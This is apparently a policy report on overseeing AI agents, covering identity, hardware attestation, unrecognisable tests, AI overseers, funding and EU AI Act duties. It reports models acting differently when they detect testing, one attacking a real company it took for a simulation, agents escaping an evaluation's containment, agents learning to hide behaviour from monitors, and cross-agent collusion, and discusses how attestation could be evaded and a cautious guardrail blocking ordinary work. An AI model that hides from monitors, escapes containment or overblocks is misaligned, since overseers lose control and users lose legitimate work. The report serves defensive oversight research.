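The problems on these lists differ in how much anyone knows about solving them. Engineers broadly know what to build for trace formats, agent identity and secure test environments, but they lack enough labour and agreement. Monitors with known error rates, tests that agents don't recognise as tests, and detection across groups of agents are applied science problems. Methods for these exist, but there are few good measurements of how well they work in realistic conditions. Verifying an AI overseer and reliably estimating the chance that an agent will do serious harm are open scientific problems, because no established method can do either for the most capable models.

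Nichols and colleagues class agent identity as an engineering problem because authentication has a long history. The main obstacle is adoption. As Chan and colleagues point out, an identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it. Some popular agents already ignore robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should not access.

Existing logins solve part of the problem. If the bank's agent signs in to a credit bureau, the bureau can attribute its searches to the bank's account. But many online accounts are pseudonymous, and Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for agents that deal directly with each other. Attaching a name to everything an agent produces wouldn't be enough either, because people can remove the labels and the name may be private.

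Under the proposed approach, identity binding, someone verifies the identity of a person or company, then links it to one running copy of an agent, with its own history, tools and memory. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when there is a legal reason, much as a vehicle registry does with the names behind number plates. A website would then learn only that some real person or company is responsible for the agent.

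A practical exercise could show whether agents' actions can be traced to the company responsible. Suppose forty companies let their agents exchange 1,000 requests, many of them passed through two or three other agents. Investigators see only the final action and have to name the company responsible. If they get 99% right within an hour, and the system accepts no more than one of 1,000 forged identifiers, it would be reasonable to call the problem solved. A company couldn't pass this test with paperwork, though the exact thresholds are debatable.

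Secure test environments also need mostly engineering. Casper and Mindermann say that methods for giving outside evaluators safe access to a model are known to be possible. Ideally, the evaluator couldn't copy the model's parameters and the developer couldn't see which tests the evaluator ran. After the summer of 2026, hiding the tests from the developer looks risky unless someone else is monitoring the agents. Participants in the workshop that Nichols and colleagues describe also wanted a standard test environment, because without one researchers can't compare their defences directly.

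### Hardware attestation

An agent identifier doesn't show what software the agent is running. The bank might register version 4 of its onboarding agent, which passed a regulator's tests, and then run version 5, or run version 4 with the monitor switched off. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) treats this as a deeper layer of identity that could address the problem.

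Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that the bank's cloud provider is running version 4 with its monitor. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software before loading it. Changing one character of the software changes the fingerprint.
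3. The agent and its monitor run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps code and data from the operating system and even from the machine's owner.
4. A checking service sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number together with the fingerprints, so nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.
5. The checking service verifies the signature, compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software, and reports to the regulator.

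The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, calls the chip's side the attester, the checking service the verifier and the regulator the relying party. Separating these roles lets the regulator rely on the result without seeing the bank's software.

If every step works, the regulator knows that a genuine chip loaded exactly the approved files. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, a guarantee processor that issues "receipts" for what data a chip processed and how. An investigator could use these to reconstruct how a model produced a particular output. Casper and Mindermann add that attestations could cover who is running a workload, where, and how much computing it uses.

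But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the approved software is safe. Version 4 can still pull the wrong director's credit history. *Who Governs the Machine?* argues that governing agents would also require proof of what an agent can do, which it calls capability attestation. Nichols and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour changes as its interactions alter its memory, so an agent whose original files match may act differently from the one the regulator tested. The agent may also call tools on other companies' servers, which the attestation doesn't cover.

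A cheater can also work around the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that malicious chips could exchange data without logging it, or that a malicious processor could send unlogged instructions to an honest AI chip. One remedy is for the main processor to list every chip in the cluster in its certificate to expose additions and omissions. This still wouldn't reveal a second cluster that produces no certificates.

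The owner also physically possesses the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that if owners can modify chips to get past the controls, governments have to know where the chips are so they can use inspectors and cameras to check for tampering. Governments could trust tamper-resistant chips without knowing where they are.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates attestation of AI workloads as still needing research and development before governments can depend on it. Most trusted execution environments protect the general-purpose processor, but NVIDIA's H100 has one on the AI chip itself. According to an earlier source that the paper cites, these protections did not yet work across several AI chips at once. NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would support this, so the limit may be less severe on newer hardware.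 It matters most for training, which can use thousands of chips, but it also affects answering requests, since large models often need several chips for that.

Regulators want attestation mainly because it could let them check a claim without learning trade secrets. The alternatives are more intrusive because inspectors would have to read large amounts of code or rerun some of the work. A bank supervisor probably doesn't need attestation much, because it can visit the bank and punish it for lying. Attestation is more useful when inspectors can't visit, for example when one country wants to verify another's compliance with an AI treaty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cautions that attestation works best alongside institutions such as compute reporting. Reuel and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware monitoring to spy on people who use the chips legitimately.

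### Tests that agents do not recognise

A test predicts how an agent will behave in deployment only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings. Casper and Mindermann report that some leading models can now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour in response. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related risks, found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo could draw no reliable conclusion about the model's alignment.

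In the breaches of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real company after concluding that it was in a simulation. More realistic tests could make this mistake more likely, because a model that has met many convincing fake companies in training may have good reason to think that a real one is fake too. Researchers therefore need both tests that agents can't recognise and agents that behave well whether or not they believe their surroundings are real.

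Current work tries to remove cues that reveal a test, make evaluations harder to game, and monitor agents for suspicious behaviour during the test. At the bank, a tester could take a real onboarding case from last year, change the names, and add a document with hidden instructions. The case would keep messy details, such as badly scanned pages and irrelevant emails, that invented cases tend to lack. The test would have to run on copies of the bank's systems so that any harmful behaviour did no real damage.

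To measure progress, a tester could show the agent 1,000 runs, half real and half tests, and ask it which are which. An agent that was only guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%. But an agent might recognise a test without admitting it, so a score in that range wouldn't prove that it couldn't tell them apart. A more demanding test would require the rate of misbehaviour in tests to match the rate that investigators later find in real use, within a margin the testers stated beforehand. The result would hold only for the model tested, and for rare misbehaviour the comparison could take months of real use.

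Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) draw a broader conclusion in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, based on a workshop at the Brookings Institution and Carnegie Mellon University. They say many evaluation practices don't suit systems that act over time and pursue open-ended goals. The same model can also get different results with different tools, memory or instructions, so Casper and Mindermann want evaluators to report the whole set-up. A score for the model alone is of limited use to a bank whose agent uses a different harness from the one tested.

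Measuring a monitor's error rate on long runs is simpler in concept but takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of one kind of harmful run, a tester needs about 300 planted examples with no misses. With one miss, the number rises to about 470. If each run lasts eight hours, 300 examples take 2,400 hours of agent time, and someone has to write 300 convincing cases. The tester would then have to repeat the process for each additional kind of harm.

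Detection across groups of agents is at an earlier stage because researchers have few realistic environments in which to study it. Casper and Mindermann give the example of a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers but unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave slightly differently. Such failures are hard to produce in a laboratory. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, the Cooperative AI Foundation requests research proposals for environments in which many advanced agents interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory and economic constraints. Without such environments, researchers can hardly measure how often a detector misses collusion between agents.

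### Can one AI system vouch for another?

AI developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in their own safety work. Casper and Mindermann say nobody has verified that these overseers are aligned, and they call this a core research gap. Adding another AI to check the overseer doesn't solve the problem, because that AI's alignment would also need to be verified. Researchers are trying to help weaker overseers by giving them more computing power, or by having two capable systems argue opposite sides for them to judge, but these methods might not work for systems far more capable than people.

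Looking inside the overseer for hidden flaws is also difficult. TrojAI, a US government research programme, has spent millions over six years on detecting deliberately corrupted models. Nichols and colleagues report some success, but the techniques depend on knowing something about the relevant examples in advance, and nobody had extended them to the most advanced models.

Some researchers want quantitative guarantees, like those engineers give for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Nobody can give a strong guarantee about how a leading model will behave with present methods. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a given property, is more promising for the software around the model. A proof that a network filter never forwards data to an unlisted address would hold no matter how capable the agent was. Containment would still depend on the hardware and on every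 service the proof left out, which is where the agents in OpenAI's July evaluation got through.

Scientist AI is an attempt to judge each action before an agent takes it. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, is working on it. The system would be non-agentic, meaning it would estimate and explain but not pursue goals in the world. Casper and Mindermann describe how it might work as a guardrail. The agent proposes an action, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action violates any plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and software blocks the action if the probability is too high. Because the guardrail would have no goals of its own, it should also be less likely to collude with the agent it checks.

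Suppose the bank's rule is "do not share a client's personal data without permission", and the agent is about to send the summary with the passport numbers to the accountant. The client's request to copy in the accountant could count as permission, or it could cover routine correspondence but not passport numbers. Since the second reading is plausible, the guardrail should assign the email a high probability of breaking the rule and block it. This caution is also the guardrail's main drawback, because almost any useful action breaks some reading of a vague rule.

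Long runs require very low limits on the risk of each action. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a 0.1% chance of a violation. If a run contained a hundred actions just under that limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be nearly 10%. To keep that chance below 1%, the limit would have to be about 0.01% per action. The guardrail would need to distinguish a one-in-ten-thousand risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, in situations that may be new to it.

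Casper and Mindermann say that certain approaches could guarantee the identification of unsafe actions with quantitative error bounds. This is still a hope, and it would be hard to demonstrate convincingly. If experts found no violations among 30,000 actions that a guardrail had rated as less than 0.01% likely to be unsafe, they could be about 95% confident that the true violation rate was no higher than 0.01%. But a capable agent wouldn't choose its actions at random, and it might find the few that the guardrail misjudges. The problem would be solved if the stated error bound held even for actions chosen by a stronger agent trained to defeat the guardrail, and if the guardrail still let most ordinary work through. The experts would also have to recognise violations, which becomes harder as agents do more complicated work.

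### Where the agendas disagree

Nichols and colleagues start with the secure design of individual agents, because closing off points of attack early leaves defenders with less to guard. Chan and colleagues argue, in effect, that making individual agents safer can't determine how agents from different companies deal with each other. They don't explicitly say what to fund first, but they note that a rollback tool helps the first bank that installs it, while a communication protocol is useless until someone else adopts it too.

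This is a reason for a single company with little money to start with its own agents. The bank has good reason to pay for its own rollback tool but little reason to develop an identity system that mostly benefits other companies, so a government's money would probably do more good if spent on the identity system.

Research on monitoring also competes for attention with research on safer design. Nichols and colleagues warn that logs written by agents might not match what the agents did, and that someone could alter them before an investigator reads them. Casper and Mindermann suggest limiting an agent's autonomy, the range of tasks it can do, or its skill at them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very good at that one task but doesn't act on its own, so it is easy to control. The bank could likewise use a narrow program to match directors with their credit files instead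 of leaving the choice to a general agent. This would be a better fix for the mistaken credit search than any monitor, but companies buy general agents because they can't build a narrow program for every task.

The two approaches can also undermine each other. A developer could train an agent to avoid behaviour that sets off the monitor. Casper and Mindermann caution that this could make the monitor less reliable, because the agent may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. Developers therefore have to keep some monitors out of training, even when using them would make the agent appear better behaved.

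Oversight research might also speed up the capabilities that make oversight necessary. Casper and Mindermann warn of "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that brings no net safety benefit. They are concerned about methods for overseeing systems too capable for people to judge. If an AI judge can reliably grade work that no human can, a developer can use its grades to train a still more capable system, which people would be even less able to monitor. Yet the Singapore Consensus also lists improving this kind of oversight among its research frontiers, so its contributors evidently think some of the work is worth the risk.

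The risk varies a lot between problems. A common trace format does almost nothing to make a model more capable. Scientist AI is harder to assess because a system that predicted the consequences of actions very accurately could also help an agent plan. Commercial value is a poor guide to the risk. Casper and Mindermann themselves promote agent safety research as a way to remove barriers to adoption, and by that measure even a better sandbox would look risky because it puts more agents into use. Funders would learn more by asking whether people can still check a sample of the AI overseer's verdicts themselves. If they can't, the research may be helping developers build systems that nobody can supervise.

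## How much is spent on this research, and how much is needed?

Funders rarely publish how much of their AI safety money goes to containing or monitoring agents. They announce totals for broad programmes, and a single grant may pay for a monitoring tool, a mathematical theory of alignment and rented chips. The known sums give a rough idea of the field's size, but they can't be added up to find total spending on this work.

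### The money that funders have announced

The largest programme belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved that much and paid out several hundred million dollars. In 2024 it gave about $7.6 million, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

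Much of the billion is for disease research, jobs and community groups. The part closest to AI safety is the AI resilience programme, headed by Wojciech Zaremba. When he wrote *Resilience in the age of AI*, he was finalising more than $130 million in grants covering biological threats, cyber defence, model safety and young people. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million to cover independent testing, industry standards and basic research. The share for monitoring AI agents is presumably smaller, although Zaremba promised further grants and the total may have grown a lot since.

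BetaKit reports that LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, has secured CAD 300 million (about US$216 million at US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar) from the Canadian and German governments. LawZero had raised just over US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, the proposed guardrail for agents, so a large part of the government funding arguably counts as monitoring research. But the funding also pays for computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin, and BetaKit does not report how the money is divided.

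The British government's October 2026 package includes more than £700 million for AI, of which over £415 million is for AI security, according to the trade body techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million of the security money for biosecurity and £130 million for projects that use AI to strengthen cyber defences. Another £120 million is for AISI. This is the only large item likely to support much research on containing agents, though AISI also has to test new models and develop technical standards.

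Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. The unit sounds more like an emergency service than a research programme.

AISI already had £240 million from the government's 2025 Spending Review, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. If both sums cover three years, AISI will have about £120 million ($160 million) a year. Congress allowed up to $10 million for AISI's American counterpart in the 2024 budget, but that figure is too old to be a good guide to current spending.

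Smaller funds support outside researchers. AISI's Alignment Project has more than £27 million and awarded its first 60 grants in February 2026, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, and the Government of Canada (2025) contributed CAD 1 million. The projects span fields such as economics, cryptography and cognitive science, so most of them probably have little to do with monitoring agents.

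Two funding efforts are much closer to the subject. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and others have a $10 million call for multi-agent safety research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, which studies how to use models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Monitoring is a big part of that work.

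Private investors are also paying for monitoring. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator has backed 106 companies connected with monitoring agents, and that three others, Braintrust, LangChain and Judgment Labs, have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. The same article puts the number of agents in the Hugging Face incident at about 12,000, ten times METR's count, so its other figures need some caution.

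| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose | Status | Share for containment or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Year from March 2026 | Disease research, jobs, AI resilience, communities | Approved; several hundred million paid | Unknown, probably a few per cent |
| Canada and Germany | CAD 300 million | Not stated | LawZero's research, staff and computing | Announced | Possibly most of it |
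| UK government, for AISI | £240 million | 2025 Spending Review | Testing and research | Budgeted | Unknown |
| UK government, for AISI | £120 million more | Not stated | Testing, research and standards | Announced October 2026 | Unknown |
| UK government | £40 million | Not stated | National Agentic Security Unit | Announced | All, but mainly for operations |
| UK government | £130 million | Not stated | Cyber Shield and vulnerability centre | Announced | Probably little |
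| US Congress | Up to $10 million | 2024 budget | US AI institute | Authorised | Unknown |
| Alignment Project's backers | Over £27 million | Since 2025 | Alignment research | 60 projects awarded | Unknown, probably a minority |
| Coefficient Giving | $36 million | Not stated | Redwood Research | Awarded | Probably a large part |
| Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others | $10 million | Not stated | Multi-agent safety | Call announced | Probably a large part |
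| Venture investors | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Up to 2026 | Three firms' monitoring and development tools | Invested | Mostly products; research share unknown |

Adding these rows together would give a misleading total because they cover different periods and some of them overlap, since AISI both runs the Alignment Project and contributes to it. The table also leaves out the money AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may be the largest sum of all. Zaremba describes that spending as substantial, but the companies don't publish how much of it goes to monitoring.

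### Compared with data centres

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware report published after their first-quarter results. They spent $496.7 billion in the first nine months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*, which draws on company filings. If they spend as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the year's total will be about $699 billion, close to the planned amount.

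The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion is about 0.14% of the planned $725 billion, or roughly twelve hours of that spending. The $130 million for AI resilience equals about an hour and a half of it.

The comparison shows that the industry could afford far more safety research with little effect on its finances, but not how much research is needed. Companies expect to earn money from data centres for years, and doubling the number of data centres doesn't double the number of unsolved problems in monitoring. The filings also don't separate AI from other uses of data centres, and some of the chips in them run safety experiments. The billion in the comparison is one charity's giving, mostly to other causes.

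It would be fairer to compare each company's spending on safety research with its spending on all AI research. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in the journal *Science* for major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This target still shows how large a change they wanted, but it is a share of budgets, not an estimate of what the research would cost.

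Such a target would produce very large sums today. Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. If half of that went on AI research, which is only a guess, a third of the research budget would be $2 billion a year from one company. That money would cover all kinds of safety work, and there is no reason to think containment and monitoring could use anywhere near that much.

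### A rough cost for the research

One can also start from the work itself. The following is an illustration, not a forecast:

**20 problems × 3 teams × 10 people × $500,000 = $300 million a year, before computing costs**

Merging the research agendas would plausibly leave twenty distinct problems. Each problem gets three teams because some approaches will fail, and because a monitor's error rates are more believable if a different group has measured them. The $500,000 per researcher covers salary, benefits, support staff and an office. That is high for a university and low for a leading AI company.

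Each of these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. With ten problems, two teams on each and $250,000 a person, the total falls to $50 million. With forty problems, three teams on each and $1 million a person, it rises to $1.2 billion. Even with this range, it would be hard to defend a claim that the research needs only $5 million a year, or that it needs $100 billion.

Typical grants are much smaller than the $5 million a year that a team costs in this illustration. Alignment Project grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. If the first 60 projects had used the whole £27 million, the average grant would have been £450,000, or about $600,000, enough to pay one person for a little over a year at the illustration's rate. An earlier £5 million fund, announced in DSIT's *Cutting-Edge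 Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, capped grants at £200,000, enough for about six months of one researcher's time. One of the fund's aims was research into controls that let people monitor autonomous systems and intervene.

Grants of this size can support a doctoral student with an idea for a monitor, but they are far too small to fund hundreds of realistic eight-hour agent runs or a test environment that many laboratories can share.

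Computing could raise the total well above $300 million. LawZero's government funding would support one team in the illustration for 43 years, but LawZero is spending it on the next phase of a single research programme. The difference is probably due to the cost of training and running large models. If four of the twenty problems needed projects of that scale, at $50 million a year each, those four alone would cost $200 million a year.

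### Research is only part of the bill

Research produces methods that many organisations can use, but monitoring costs money every time an agent runs, and research grants don't cover that. For a company that spends $100 million a year running agents, the cheapest tiered monitoring systems would add 1%, or $1 million. Partnership on AI has warned that monitoring could cost as much as running the agents, which would add $100 million.

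Human review can cost more than the computing. At $60 an hour, the hypothetical bank would spend about $18 million a year on the 834 daily hours of review it needed with one monitor, compared with about $200,000 on the nine daily hours it needed with two independent monitors. Seventeen such banks would together save more than the $300 million in the illustration.

The calculation depends on finding two monitors whose errors are independent, and researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that. But it suggests the research could pay for itself even without counting the value of preventing harm, so it is odd that companies don't simply fund it.

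### Why companies may spend too little

Companies hold back from funding this research partly because their rivals would share the benefits. Suppose a better monitoring method would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of ten companies $3 million. Together they would save $30 million, but a company that paid for the work alone would lose $7 million, so each would rather wait for another to do it. Keeping the method secret can reduce the problem by letting the developer sell it, but then fewer people can check it. Secrecy doesn't help with a shared trace format, because other companies need to know the format to use it.

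Much of the harm also falls on other people. If a safeguard costs $5 million a year and prevents $20 million of expected damage, it is worth having. But if only $2 million of that damage would fall on the developer, the developer loses $3 million by buying it. In the breaches of 2026, much of the harm fell on Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked, which were not running the tests. The developers did suffer some of the consequences, including paused training and bad publicity, so they have some incentive to prevent such incidents.

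A joint fund lets companies share the cost of research that benefits everyone. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with philanthropic partners, set one up in late 2023, called the AI Safety Fund. It had a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's operating expenses last year. If each company hoped the others would pay, the fund would probably be small, but the companies may also have thought that their own laboratories would use the money better.

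The main reply is that customers want agents that work. A bank won't keep paying for an agent that opens accounts for the wrong people, so the seller has a reason to invest in monitoring without public money. The growth of monitoring companies supports this. Two older firms, Arize and Galileo, have found buyers, and Inc. Russia reports that Apollo Research launched a commercial monitor called Watcher in February. Watcher runs tiered checks on a coding agent's actions before they take effect.

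This reply is right about failures that customers notice and suffer from. It is much weaker when the bank's agent wrongly rejects an applicant, because the applicant didn't buy the agent and may never learn what happened. It also doesn't apply to developers' internal tests, which have no customers and where most of the known breaches of 2026 began. Venture funding also goes mostly to selling and improving products. Investors have little reason to pay for a neutral measurement of how often a product misses harm, especially if the result might be embarrassing.

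Public and charitable money would therefore do the most good funding work that no customer will pay for, such as common trace formats, independent tests of monitors, and research on harms to outsiders. Tools that help developers find out why an agent made a mistake, such as filling in the wrong spreadsheet cell, will attract investors anyway.

### Funders whose wealth depends on AI companies

Philanthropy could fill the gap, but much of the new money is shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025. About $140.2 billion of this was equity in OpenAI and $26.8 billion rights to more shares, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit began that year with about $14 million on hand.

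Others plan to give on a similar scale. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Elon Musk could together give nearly $300 billion to philanthropy. A third of that would come from the 5% of itself that Anthropic has promised to a new fund, assuming the company is valued at $2 trillion when it lists its shares. La Nación found no detailed plans for spending the money, some of which may go to workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

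Stan reports a projection from Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth will add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. OpenAI has since delayed its listing and cut its latest fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Its new valuation of $1.25 trillion is still well above March's $852 billion, so the wealth remains, but donations may arrive later than grant-seekers hoped.

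A serious accident involving agents might lower the value of AI companies, leaving safety funders who own shares in them with less money just as demand for their grants rose. These funders could protect themselves by selling some shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere, though a foundation that owns about a quarter of a company can't sell quickly without lowering the price.

Researchers whose salaries are funded by shares in AI companies also have a conflict of interest. If they concluded that companies should deploy fewer agents until monitoring improves, acting on their advice could lower the value of those shares, so they might soften the conclusion without anyone asking them to. OpenAI says its contribution to the Alignment Project has no influence on which projects AISI chooses. The contribution is about a fifth of the total, too small to dominate the fund. This arrangement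 seems much better than a company awarding grants directly to its own critics.

Government funding is less exposed to AI share prices, which makes the British and LawZero money more valuable than its size suggests. But governments have their own interests, and ministers present both LawZero and AISI partly as ways to strengthen their national AI industries.

### Would more money help?

Until recently, a lack of money held back some of this work. The AI Safety Fund chose one set of grantees from more than 100 proposals. Reviewers may have rejected many of the others because they were weak, but some good proposals probably went unfunded for lack of money.

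The constraint now seems to be shifting from money towards people. The illustration requires 600 researchers, and funding alone doesn't produce experienced ones. If funding doubles and the number of capable researchers stays the same, much of the extra money will go on higher salaries. Funders also need staff who can tell a promising monitor from a useless one. The OpenAI Foundation describes its team as "still small" and is recruiting for more than 20 roles, including one to build its grantmaking systems. Its small team could explain why it has approved $1 billion but paid only several hundred million, although funders normally pay large grants in instalments.

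Funding can slowly ease the shortage of people by paying for doctoral places and for engineers to move from other parts of computer security. This should help sooner with engineering problems such as agent identity than with verifying an AI overseer, because nobody yet knows which skills that verification will need.

Computing power is easier to buy, and developers can also donate it. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new biosecurity laboratory, twice the £100 million the government is giving it. Similar credits would help researchers who need thousands of hours of agent runs to test a monitor. They would be less useful to a team that wants to train its own model, and they would leave researchers dependent on the companies whose agents they are studying.

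Access to the most capable models is the hardest constraint to remove with money. OpenAI says outside teams are essential for exploratory work where AI companies have no particular advantage. But it also told Business Today that leading developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on advanced models and large-scale computing. Much of the research on monitoring is of this kind, including building probes and testing whether a monitor works on next year's agents. Outside researchers would need early access to those agents to run such tests.

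Even a rich government can lose this access for reasons that a bigger budget would not fix. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them. The British government negotiated with the White House, and AISI had resumed testing by 12 October, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

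## What do laws and bills already demand of these tools?

Some legal duties require a company to be able to do something, such as stop a model or produce a log, while others only require it to write a plan, file a report or hire an auditor. Most of the AI-specific duties in force in December 2026 concern documents, tests and reports. The strongest requirements for a working capability are in European rules that don't apply yet and in American bills that Congress hasn't passed.

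Many of these texts also depend on a tool they never mention. For example, a duty to report an incident within fifteen days achieves nothing if nobody notices the incident.

### Logs and monitoring in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness. The bank's onboarding agent is a borderline case. The bank's clients are companies, whose credit falls outside that category, but the agent also reads the directors' personal credit histories and may set a credit limit. A cautious bank would assume that the duties apply. If it built the agent itself on a rented model, it would probably count as both the agent's provider, responsible for the design, and its deployer. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027.

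Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. Ordinary logging software can do this for tool calls inside one bank.

The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. For other systems, a company has to work out which events are relevant. The bank could record that its agent ran a credit search but not the birth date it used, and the log would then not help anyone discover that the agent had searched for the wrong director. A strict supervisor could say that such a log fails Article 12's purpose, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

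Article 26 requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The hypothetical bank with a terabyte of traces a day would have to store about 180 terabytes, which is affordable. More importantly, the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. Other companies hold part of the record, so the bank could comply fully and still be unable to reconstruct a run.

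The same article requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules it is already subject to under financial law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but those rules mostly predate agents. The wrong credit search would also not trigger the duty to suspend unless a monitor caught it, because the bank would otherwise have no reason to suspect a problem.

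Article 72 gives providers a similar duty after a system is on the market. They must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. Software companies already collect performance data from customers, but detecting harm that arises when several companies' agents interact is much harder.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must run state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and keep the model secure. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The "state of the art" standard is lenient because a developer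 can meet it with the best available test, even if the model detects that it is being tested. But the standard also gets stricter as tests improve, without any change in the law.

### What "effectively overseen" can mean

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. If an agent takes 5,000 actions an hour and a reviewer needs ten seconds to look at each, one reviewer can review 360 an hour, so the bank would need fourteen reviewers for one agent. Ten seconds is also too short to tell whether the agent picked the right director.

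The Act almost certainly doesn't require a person to confirm every result. Article 14 does require this for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The legislators evidently chose not to extend that requirement to other systems. For those, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, guard against trusting it too readily, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

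A stop button may not be enough to meet this requirement, though a provider might claim it is. If a person takes twenty minutes to notice a problem and press the button, the agent will have taken nearly 1,700 more actions, some of them irreversible. An agent stopped halfway through an onboarding may also be in an unsafe state.

A better reading is that a person has to see the evidence for a consequential decision before its effects become irreversible. The bank might find that only 20 of the 5,000 actions each hour are hard to undo, such as sending a rejection email or a document outside the bank. If the harness held those 20 for review, one reviewer could spend three minutes on each. For a rejection email, the reviewer would need to see which credit file the agent had relied on, since the email alone would look fine. Software would monitor the other actions, but people would have to check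 its alarms. If it flagged 1% of actions and each flag took five minutes to check, the bank would need at least four more people.

Planted cases could also give "effectively" a measurable meaning. If a bank's overseers stopped only 5 out of 100 in time, it would be hard to call the oversight effective, however good the screen and the training were. Article 14 sets no pass mark, and people could reasonably disagree about whether 60 or 95 is enough.

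The article also requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. This can be read to mean that a bank must fit the agent to the oversight it can provide. If four reviewers can properly supervise 2,000 actions an hour, the bank would have to slow the agent to 2,000 or take the risky decisions away from it. The text supports this reading at least as well as the one banks will be tempted to adopt, which is that the agent's speed is fixed and they need only do whatever oversight is feasible at that speed.

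The Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity, so compliance will initially depend on their judgement. National authorities can investigate afterwards. For banks, that authority is normally the financial supervisor, which knows about lending.

### A legal duty to have an off switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is much more direct about the tool it requires. The bill covers companies that offer an AI system through a hosted service or programming interface, if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, and it brought in at least $500 million the year before. The bill wouldn't cover the bank, because the bank uses its agent only for its own work, but it might cover the bank's model provider.

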